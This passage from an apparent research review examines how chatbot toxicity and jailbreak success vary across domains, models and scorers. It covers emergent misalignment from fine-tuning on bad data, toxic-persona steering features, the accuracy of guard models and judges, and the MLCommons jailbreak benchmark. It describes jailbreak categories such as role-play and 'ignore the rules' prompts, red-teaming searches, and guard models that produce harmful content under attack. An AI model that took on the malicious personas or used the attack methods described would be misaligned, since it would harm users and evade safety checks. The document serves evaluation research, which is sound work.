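The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters in the training text. It also activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona, which links fine-tuning to the instructions discussed above. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

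Steering normal GPT-4o towards these features made it misaligned, but the researchers had picked the features for that effect. Steering the fine-tuned models away from them reduced misalignment, which is more convincing evidence. The same features worked in models trained on different fields. A correlation between the features and bad behaviour couldn't have shown that the features cause it, because fine-tuning might have changed both independently.

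Wang and colleagues explain the result by what a model learns in pretraining. It learns to write as many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can then teach the model separate errors about medicine, or it can make the model more like a character who gives bad advice. The second change makes all 6,000 training answers more likely at once, and it affects other subjects because the character isn't confined to medicine.

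The toxic persona feature controls only some of what went wrong. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which depended on other features, such as one for sarcasm. The main test defined misalignment as malicious intent towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and did not count insults. Much of what it detected was therefore harmful content rather than toxic replies.

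The effects of good training can also spread to unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on 120 correct health answers cut the score to 0.5%. The model trained on health answers still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, which suggests that a model's general character is partly separate from its skill at writing secure code.

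Later work repeated the steering results outside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering a single feature. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their misalignment rates close to the original levels. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The character evidently comes partly from pretraining data, but from a type of story that can appear in many subjects.

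### Comparing fine-tuning domains

Misalignment matters here only if it includes abuse, which one recent benchmark measures separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, including wrong financial advice, wrong mathematics and insecure code. They tested all 104 combinations of model and dataset for eight kinds of bad behaviour, with about 400 test items for each kind.

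For each dataset, they removed any test item from the same domain (here a subject or professional field). Without this step, a model trained on risky financial advice could fail a question about making money quickly by doing exactly what it was trained to do. They report each change as a share of the room that was left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after. A rise from 10% to 28% gives 18/90, or 0.2.

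Averaged over the datasets, the shift in abusive and toxic content was 0.64 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, between 0.16 and 0.19 for four older Gemma and Qwen models, and 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3.8-27B did not change. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts barely changed on the benchmark as a whole, so neither the test prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain most of the effect.

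Training on harmful or incorrect material can thus make a model more abusive on other subjects. The test prompts target the measured behaviours, so the results don't show how often a fine-tuned model would insult someone who had asked an ordinary question. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on ability tests and gave many more incoherent answers, so some of its large shift may reflect general damage.

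The choice of model clearly matters. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because of its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method did not change one of the pathways in most of its layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Which dataset looks most dangerous depends on the test. On the eight questions from the original study, models trained on wrong financial advice averaged 18% misaligned answers, compared with 17% for those trained to be sycophantic and 8% for those trained to invent facts. On the full benchmark, the sycophancy and invented-facts datasets caused an overall shift more than twice as large as financial advice did. Across all the datasets, 21% of pairs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The eight questions are still a reasonable guide to abuse, since they account for 76%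 of its variation between fine-tuned models.

Training these models on insecure code gave a score of 0% on the eight questions, although insecure code started this line of research. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a related pattern, that within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. A possible explanation is that a bad answer can imply something about the character giving it only if the model has enough knowledge of the field to distinguish it from a good one. If so, the spread of misalignment to other subjects would depend on the model's knowledge of the subject it was trained on.

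### Financial training with opposite results

Most companies that fine-tune a model for a professional field use good data, not deliberately bad advice. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, trained five models on about two million filtered examples, 54% of them financial. They sent each model 860 adversarial prompts in nine categories, such as disinformation and prejudice, and scored the replies with Detoxify, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

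They report the change in each model's average score as a percentage of its starting model's score. The starting scores in the table follow from those percentages.

| Model | Starting score | Score after financial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8B | 0.016 | 0.061 | +285% |
| Llama, 70B | 0.025 | 0.075 | +193% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.024 | 0.026 | +7% |
| Gemma, 12B | 0.033 | 0.017 | −49% |
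| Qwen, 32B | 0.033 | 0.011 | −66% |

The percentage increases look large because the starting scores are so low. If every reply scored either 0 or 1, the 285% rise would mean going from about 14 toxic replies in 860 to about 53, which would still be much worse. But averages can also rise because many harmless replies score slightly higher, and Caillaut and colleagues give no margins of error.

The five models had the same training data, but two became more toxic, two became less toxic and one hardly changed. Neither family nor size explains the pattern, since the two Qwen models moved in opposite directions and so did the two largest models. All five also learned more about finance. For example, their accuracy at expanding English financial acronyms rose by 11% to 28%. Llama 70B's toxicity score nearly tripled although it had the smallest gain in accuracy, while Llama 8B, which had the largest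 gain, showed almost no change in toxicity.

So learning about a field doesn't reliably make a model more or less toxic. Earlier studies cited by Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, which could explain the increases but not the decreases. The decreases may come from the formal tone of financial writing or from the short answers the models learned to give, but all five models had the same exposure to both, so neither alone explains why only some became less toxic. The prompts were not mainly financial, so the test can't show whether toxicity changed in replies about finance.

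### How these causes combine with the domain

A cause unrelated to the subject can still make the rate of toxic replies differ greatly between subjects. Suppose a chatbot endorses 25% of offensive messages, whatever they are about, and is otherwise harmless. If 20% of messages on a political forum are offensive and 2% on a film forum, it will give toxic replies to 5% of the political messages and 0.5% of the film messages. A researcher who compared only these overall rates would find a tenfold difference between domains, even though the chatbot treats offensive messages the same way in both.

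Agreement of this kind could explain part of the gap between /pol/ and r/politics, particularly for hostile messages that fell just below the toxicity threshold. It is also the only one of the three causes with direct evidence from the older chatbots Ren and colleagues had in mind. The emergent misalignment studies used much later models that were deliberately trained to go wrong, so they can't show what made DialoGPT abusive.

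The evidence that domain knowledge is not the main influence on toxicity is stronger for instruction-following assistants. The same insecure code had different effects depending on the reason given for it, wrong answers in eight different fields had similar effects, and better knowledge of finance was accompanied by higher toxicity in some cases and lower toxicity in others. Personas raised ChatGPT's toxicity up to sixfold, which is about the size of the gap between /pol/ and r/politics for BlenderBot-small. The models and measures are too different for a direct comparison, but the similarity makes it hard to assume that the domain is the larger influence.

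Domain knowledge still helps determine what the abuse is about. A model playing a hostile persona has to get its insults and targets from somewhere, and ChatGPT attacked some groups more than others under every persona. Grok's instructions called for bluntness and named no target, but its training and the extremist posts it was reading could supply one. A test limited to polite conversations about films might miss this, because the same hostile instructions could produce rude criticism when the subject is film and racial hatred when it is something else.

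## How to score toxicity and measure robustness across domains

Rude criticism of a film and racial hatred also differ in how easy they are to detect. If a toxicity classifier catches most of one and little of the other, the measured difference between the two domains partly reflects the classifier's accuracy. Many of the studies of abuse used classifiers trained on comments people post for one another, which differ from conversations with an assistant.

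### Scorers trained on social media

In *ToxicChat* (the dataset, not the attack), Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how well such classifiers work on messages to an assistant. They collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna in March and April 2023. Four researchers labelled them, with help from automatic filtering, and found that about 7% were toxic.

The table gives three percentages for each scorer. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic texts that the scorer flags, and F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The last four rows show results for copies of one language model, RoBERTa, that Lin and colleagues trained on different data.

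| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa, trained on online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa, trained on abuse of conversational systems | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, trained on six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the ToxicChat dataset | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

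The Perspective API missed more than 97% of the toxic messages. Lin and colleagues explain that people on social media state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A polite request for a cruel joke lacks the hostile wording that these classifiers learned to detect. The kind of training data seems to matter more than its variety, because the model trained only on abuse of conversational systems did better than the one trained on all six older datasets.

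However, Lin and colleagues labelled only the users' messages, so the 2.7% doesn't measure how much abuse the API catches in chatbots' replies. Up to a quarter of the toxic messages were jailbreak attempts, which the API wasn't built to detect. The API would also have caught more at Si and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 than at the 0.7 Lin and colleagues used.

Developers now often use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label messages or replies as safe or unsafe. These also do worse on text from unfamiliar sources. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guard models on seven combined safety datasets and held out two others, including ToxicChat. On new examples from the seven training datasets, Qwen3Guard-8B classified 89.0% of texts correctly, and its F1 for unsafe texts was 91.3%. On the held-out datasets, its accuracy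 fell only to 81.5%, but its F1 fell to 36.9%.

Accuracy held up because most of the held-out texts were safe, so a model could miss many unsafe ones and still usually be right. F1 can also mislead because it falls when unsafe texts become rarer, even if the scorer hasn't changed. A scorer that catches 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has an F1 of about 92% when 60% of the texts are unsafe, and about 78% when 20% are.

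That effect can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop. A scorer with accuracy *A* and F1 score *F* correctly flags a share *F*(1 − *A*) / [2(1 − *F*)] of all texts as unsafe. Based on the held-out figures, this share is 15.4% for another guard model, ShieldGemma-9B, so at least 15.4% of the texts must have been unsafe. The share is 5.4% for Qwen3Guard-8B, so it missed at least 65% of the unsafe texts.

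In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. All ten did substantially worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks, and Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the public prompts had leaked into the models' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder. In either case, a scorer's published accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy in a domain where nobody has tested it. Under one jailbreak, two of the models wrote harmful content themselves instead of flagging it.

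### How far scorers disagree about the same replies

Si and colleagues sent ToxicBuddy's messages to three unfamiliar chatbots and scored the replies with the Perspective API, a dialogue safety classifier and a list of offensive words.

| Victim model | Perspective API: toxic replies to non-toxic messages | Safety classifier: unsafe replies | Word list: replies with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|
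| BlenderBot-medium | 3.27% | 2.90% | 0.07% |
| BlenderBot-large | 6.67% | 5.80% | 0.10% |
| DialoGPT | 8.27% | 3.70% | 0.00% |

The first column excludes toxic replies to toxic messages but the second includes them, so the real gap between the two classifiers on DialoGPT is at least as large as it looks. DialoGPT is the most vulnerable of the three chatbots when scored with the Perspective API, but BlenderBot-large is the most vulnerable when scored with the safety classifier.

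The choice of scorer also affects whether a change to the attack appears to help. Making ToxicBuddy's messages start with common three-word openings raised the rate on DialoGPT from 8.27% to 10.70% when measured with the Perspective API, but lowered it from 3.70% to 3.27% when measured with the safety classifier.

The API's agreement of about 93% with human labels doesn't settle which scorer to believe. Most of the 950 texts in that check were harmless, so a scorer that flagged nothing would have agreed about as often. Against the human labels, the Perspective API had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64, and the safety classifier had 0.78 and 0.27. We can use these figures to correct a measured rate:

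true rate = measured rate × precision / recall

The correction lowers the API's toxicity estimate from 8.27% to 6.8% and raises the safety classifier's from 3.70% to 10.7%, which reverses their order. Neither corrected figure is reliable, because Si and colleagues measured precision and recall on a mix of users' messages and replies from five chatbots, and the published numbers imply that only about 70 of the 950 texts were toxic. A single check on a mixed sample can't establish how a scorer behaves on one model or in one domain.

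Scorers of harmful content differ even more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models, prompted as judges, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40% of a set of replies were harmful, the trained classifier would flag about 47% of the set, and the judge with the lowest recall about 3%.

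*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's replies become less reliable on another's, and that the effect of changing the attack depends on which model is under attack. Comparisons between domains would still be usable if a scorer's error were constant, but an error that varies in this way could make an attack seem weaker in a new domain on some models and not on others. That result would seem to support Ren and colleagues' claim even though the scorer alone produced it.

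### The end of the Perspective API

Much of this evidence relies on toxicity scores from the Perspective API, which is shutting down. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the API, will keep it active until 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct support for moving to a replacement, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and argues that it was never fit for such a central role. One problem is that Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark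 also changed. A toxicity rate from 2022 and one from 2025 can therefore differ even if the chatbots behave identically.

Other faults affect comparisons between domains more directly. The API scores a text without its context, so it can't account for what a particular community counts as abuse. It gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That covers a typical BlenderBot reply, but the API would miss an insult near the end of a long answer from a current assistant.

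There is no straightforward replacement. Detoxify, the open classifier that Caillaut and colleagues used on their financial models, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name that users call. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a written definition of what to flag, so whoever writes the prompt sets the definition. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed version that researchers can cite and a clear statement of what it measures.

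Until one exists, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers (ones whose parameters anyone can download), with the version recorded. They have also published the API's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, but not the texts. A researcher can run a new scorer on the same snippets and see where its scores differ from the API's, although agreement with the API isn't evidence that the new scores are correct.

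### Eleven hazards under attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison across kinds of harm, and it uses its own scorer. The team tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, using 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. A "domain" here is a type of harm. Most of the types involve harmful content, though hate is close to what a toxic reply contains.

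Every model received each prompt first in plain form and then rewritten with jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues implemented 12 attacks but analysed only 11, because their judge couldn't properly score the replies to the other one. The judge is a group of language models that rates each reply on two scales: whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a reply counts as unsafe if it gets the maximum score on either scale.

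The resilience gap is the safe-reply rate on plain prompts minus the safe-reply rate under attack. If 90% of replies are safe before the attack and 75% are safe during it, the gap is 15 percentage points.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
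| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
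| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Rates across the hazards ranged from 1.56% to 20.31% before the attacks, a spread of almost 19 points, and from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack, a spread of about 8. General attacks seem to have removed much of the difference between hazards. Maple and colleagues explain that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that models refuse most reliably. This fits Meade and colleagues' finding that a trigger can work on one kind of harm as well as another, though the gains in their study were more even.

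The type of attack mattered more than the hazard. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format drew them 32.8% of the time. For four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct instructions to ignore the rules, the rates were 12.0% to 14.9%.

### What three unsafe replies can show

With 24 prompts and eight models, each hazard has 192 replies to plain prompts. The 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore three replies. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates, and it works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when the count is this small. For an observed rate *p* from *n* independent replies, it runs between the two values of

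(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three out of 192 gives a range of 0.5% to 4.5%. For sexual content, 39 out of 192 gives 15.2% to 26.6%.

These replies aren't independent, though. A badly worded or unusually provocative prompt may draw unsafe replies from several models, and all three violent-crime failures could have come from one prompt. If each prompt gets *m* replies, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of replies divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With eight replies per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, for example, the divisor is 3.1, so 192 replies carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. The interval for violent crimes then widens to between 0.3% and 8.5%, and the one for sexual content to between 12% and 32%. The hazards at the two ends of the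 table would still differ, but few neighbouring ones could be told apart.

Under attack there are about 11 times as many replies, but still only 24 prompts per hazard. Even a correlation of 0.05 would leave a margin of error of about 4 points either way on each rate, so the order of the hazards in that column isn't reliable.

The way Maple and colleagues chose the prompts also complicates the baseline rates. They ran a pool of about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept those that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two. They then ranked these by how many models had answered *safely* and took the top 75 for each hazard, from which two people picked 24. The baseline rates therefore describe prompts that most models refuse and a few don't, and may differ considerably from the rates for ordinary requests about the same hazard.

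The results for violent crimes show how unstable this kind of selection can be. At least two of the 12 screening models had failed on each of the 24 prompts, a failure rate of at least 17%. In the benchmark, the failure rate on these prompts was only 1.56%. The screening models may have been weaker, but some of the screening failures were probably due to chance or mistakes by the judge.

### Errors by the judge

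Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled replies. It labelled 16.4% of the unsafe replies safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. With the same false-alarm rate on the benchmark, a perfectly safe model would have an unsafe rate of 37.9%, which is higher than every figure in the table. The judge must therefore have been more accurate on the benchmark than on those 859 replies, but nobody has published by how much.

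The labelled replies came from only 15 seed prompts, with 10 attacks and 12 models. Nine people labelled the first 40 replies and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88). A single reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues report that replies to attacks are harder to judge than replies to plain prompts, because they may be written in code or as a story.

If the judge raises more false alarms under attack, the result would look the same as a resilience gap. In the extreme case, every reply it flagged was safe, both the 1.6% for plain violent-crime prompts and the 16.7% under attack, and its errors produced the whole 15-point gap. That is very unlikely, but a smaller rise in false alarms could account for part of the gap.

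Judge error could also have narrowed the differences between hazards. Let *f* be the share of safe replies the judge flags, *g* the share of unsafe replies it misses and *u* the true unsafe rate. The measured rate is

*f* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*u*

so every true difference between hazards shrinks by a factor of 1 − *f* − *g*. Under attack, *f* can be at most 14.78% if it is the same for every hazard, because the lowest measured rate is 14.78%. With that value and the published 16.4% for *g*, the measured spread of 7.88 points would correspond to a true spread of about 11.5 points. This is still well below the 19 points before the attacks, so a judge that errs equally on all hazards probably can't explain the narrowing. One that errs more on some hazards than on others could.

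### Models that did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave *fewer* unsafe replies under attack than to plain prompts. The overall average resilience gap of 7.57 points combines two very different groups. The three smallest models averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5.

The larger models may be more robust, but Maple and colleagues list other possibilities. A model may fail to decode the request, or the judge may fail to decode the answer. A model may also recognise the form of a known jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains. To test this, researchers could put harmless requests in the same form. A model that refuses those too has learned to recognise jailbreaks rather than harmful content, and might do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

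The attacks may also be better suited to smaller models. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by trying it on three older models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the benchmark and helped generate one of the attacks, so the researchers warn that its measured gap may be too large.

MLCommons publishes results by hazard and by model but not for each hazard on each model, because its margins of error aren't yet good enough for such sensitive figures. This is sensible, but without those figures we can't fill in the four-cell comparison of domain and model. We therefore can't tell whether the narrowing happened on all eight models or only on the three that the attacks broke.

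### Finding messages that cover many domains

Researchers can't test a domain for which they have no messages. In an early solution, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. They retrained the classifier on the messages that got through and had the workers attack the new version, repeating this over three rounds. As swearing stopped working, the workers turned to tactics such as negation and figurative language, which a classifier trained on openly abusive comments tends to miss.

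A filter trained on human attacks of this kind also reduced ToxicBuddy's success, although ToxicBuddy's messages were machine-written and mostly political. When Si and colleagues added the filter, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate fell from 6.67% to 0.80% on BlenderBot-large and from 8.27% to 2.93% on DialoGPT. The filter made the chatbots noticeably less useful because it also left some innocent users without a proper answer.

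Repeated rounds reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to list. But the workers choose what to write about, and once they find a subject that fools the classifier, they have an incentive to stay with it. Several rounds might greatly improve a classifier on race and gender while hardly testing it on religion or disability.

A grid search makes coverage more even. The researcher lists hazards along one side of a grid and attack styles along the other, so 10 of each make 100 cells. A language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to fit another, the victim model answers, and a judge decides whether the new prompt beats the one already in the second cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps only the best prompt in each cell. *RainbowPlus*, the 2025 version that Shelar and Desell used as a comparison in 2026, keeps several, which gives the search more varied prompts to work from.

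The useful results are the share of cells that contain a working attack and the location of the empty cells. Suppose two searches each fill 60 of the 100 cells. The first fills six of the ten cells for every hazard, while the second fills all ten for six hazards and none for the other four. Their coverage is the same, but only the second suggests that the victim model's weaknesses depend on the hazard.

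An empty cell may also mean that the search tried it fewer times, so each cell should get the same number of attempts. The grid covers only what its designer put on the axes, usually hazards and attack styles. That leaves out the community a message comes from, even though community made more difference than subject in Si and colleagues' measurements. A designer could easily replace one of these axes with community. Human rounds and grid searches complement each other, because attacks that people discover can suggest new rows for the grid.

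Either way, the finished messages become less useful as a test once they are public, because models and guard models can learn public prompts during training, as Young's results suggest. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private for this reason. A test of a new domain should include some messages that are newer than the models.

### A test that separates domain, model and scorer

To find out how much the domain matters, a researcher should first decide which meaning of "domain" to test, then hold the others as constant as possible. To vary the subject, for example, she could take messages about five subjects from the same community, matched for length and hostility. She would also need several victim models (four would be enough to start), preferably with different training data.

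She would then build the attack on four of the subjects and three of the models. Testing it on the fifth subject with the same three models measures the loss from changing the domain, and testing it on the original four subjects with the fourth model measures the loss from changing the model. Testing it on the fifth subject with the fourth model shows whether the combined loss equals the sum of the two. Repeating this for every pairing of left-out subject and left-out model takes 20 combinations, and makes the result less likely to depend on one odd subject. Shukla and colleagues left out each subject in turn, but they kept the same models.

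Every combination needs the unaltered messages as a control, sent as many times as the attack messages. A second control would be messages rewritten by the same generator without any attempt to provoke. If these draw as many toxic replies as the attack does, rewriting alone is enough to cause the effect. For jailbreaks, putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak prompt would show whether the model is reacting to the prompt's form.

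The researcher should report the distinct success rate. To account for near-duplicates as well, she can group messages by meaning, count the groups that contain a success, and calculate the margin of error from the groups rather than from individual messages.

The scorer needs a separate check in every domain, against labels from people who know the community. Suppose a classifier flags 12% of the replies about films and 20% of those about politics, and catches 80% of toxic replies on both. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies about films but 12% of those about politics, the true rates are

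films: (12 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 12.8%

politics: (20 − 12) / (80 − 12) = 11.8%

and the apparent effect of politics was entirely false alarms.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to estimate these error rates. If 3% of replies are toxic, a random sample of 200 will contain about six toxic ones, too few to estimate recall reliably. Labeling many of the high-scoring replies and a smaller random share of the low-scoring ones, then weighting the results to match the full set, works better.

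The number of messages matters more than the number of replies. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between toxic-reply rates of 10% and 20% requires about 200 independent replies in each domain. If eight models answer every message and the correlation is again 0.3, about 76 different messages per domain would be enough. The 24 in the MLCommons benchmark are too few, but this was a first version, intended partly to find out how large the next one should be.

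Finally, the researcher should report the rate in the worst domain as well as the average. A chatbot that gives toxic replies 2% of the time in nine domains and 32% in the tenth averages 5%, far below the rate that users in the tenth domain encounter. She should also report the absolute rate with the gain over the control, because users see all the toxic replies, including those the attack didn't cause.

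Chance usually exaggerates the highest toxicity rate in a set of domains. If 11 domains all had a true rate of 10%, and each had the equivalent of 62 independent replies, the highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. The researcher should therefore retest the worst domain with new messages and publish the second result as the estimate of its toxicity rate.
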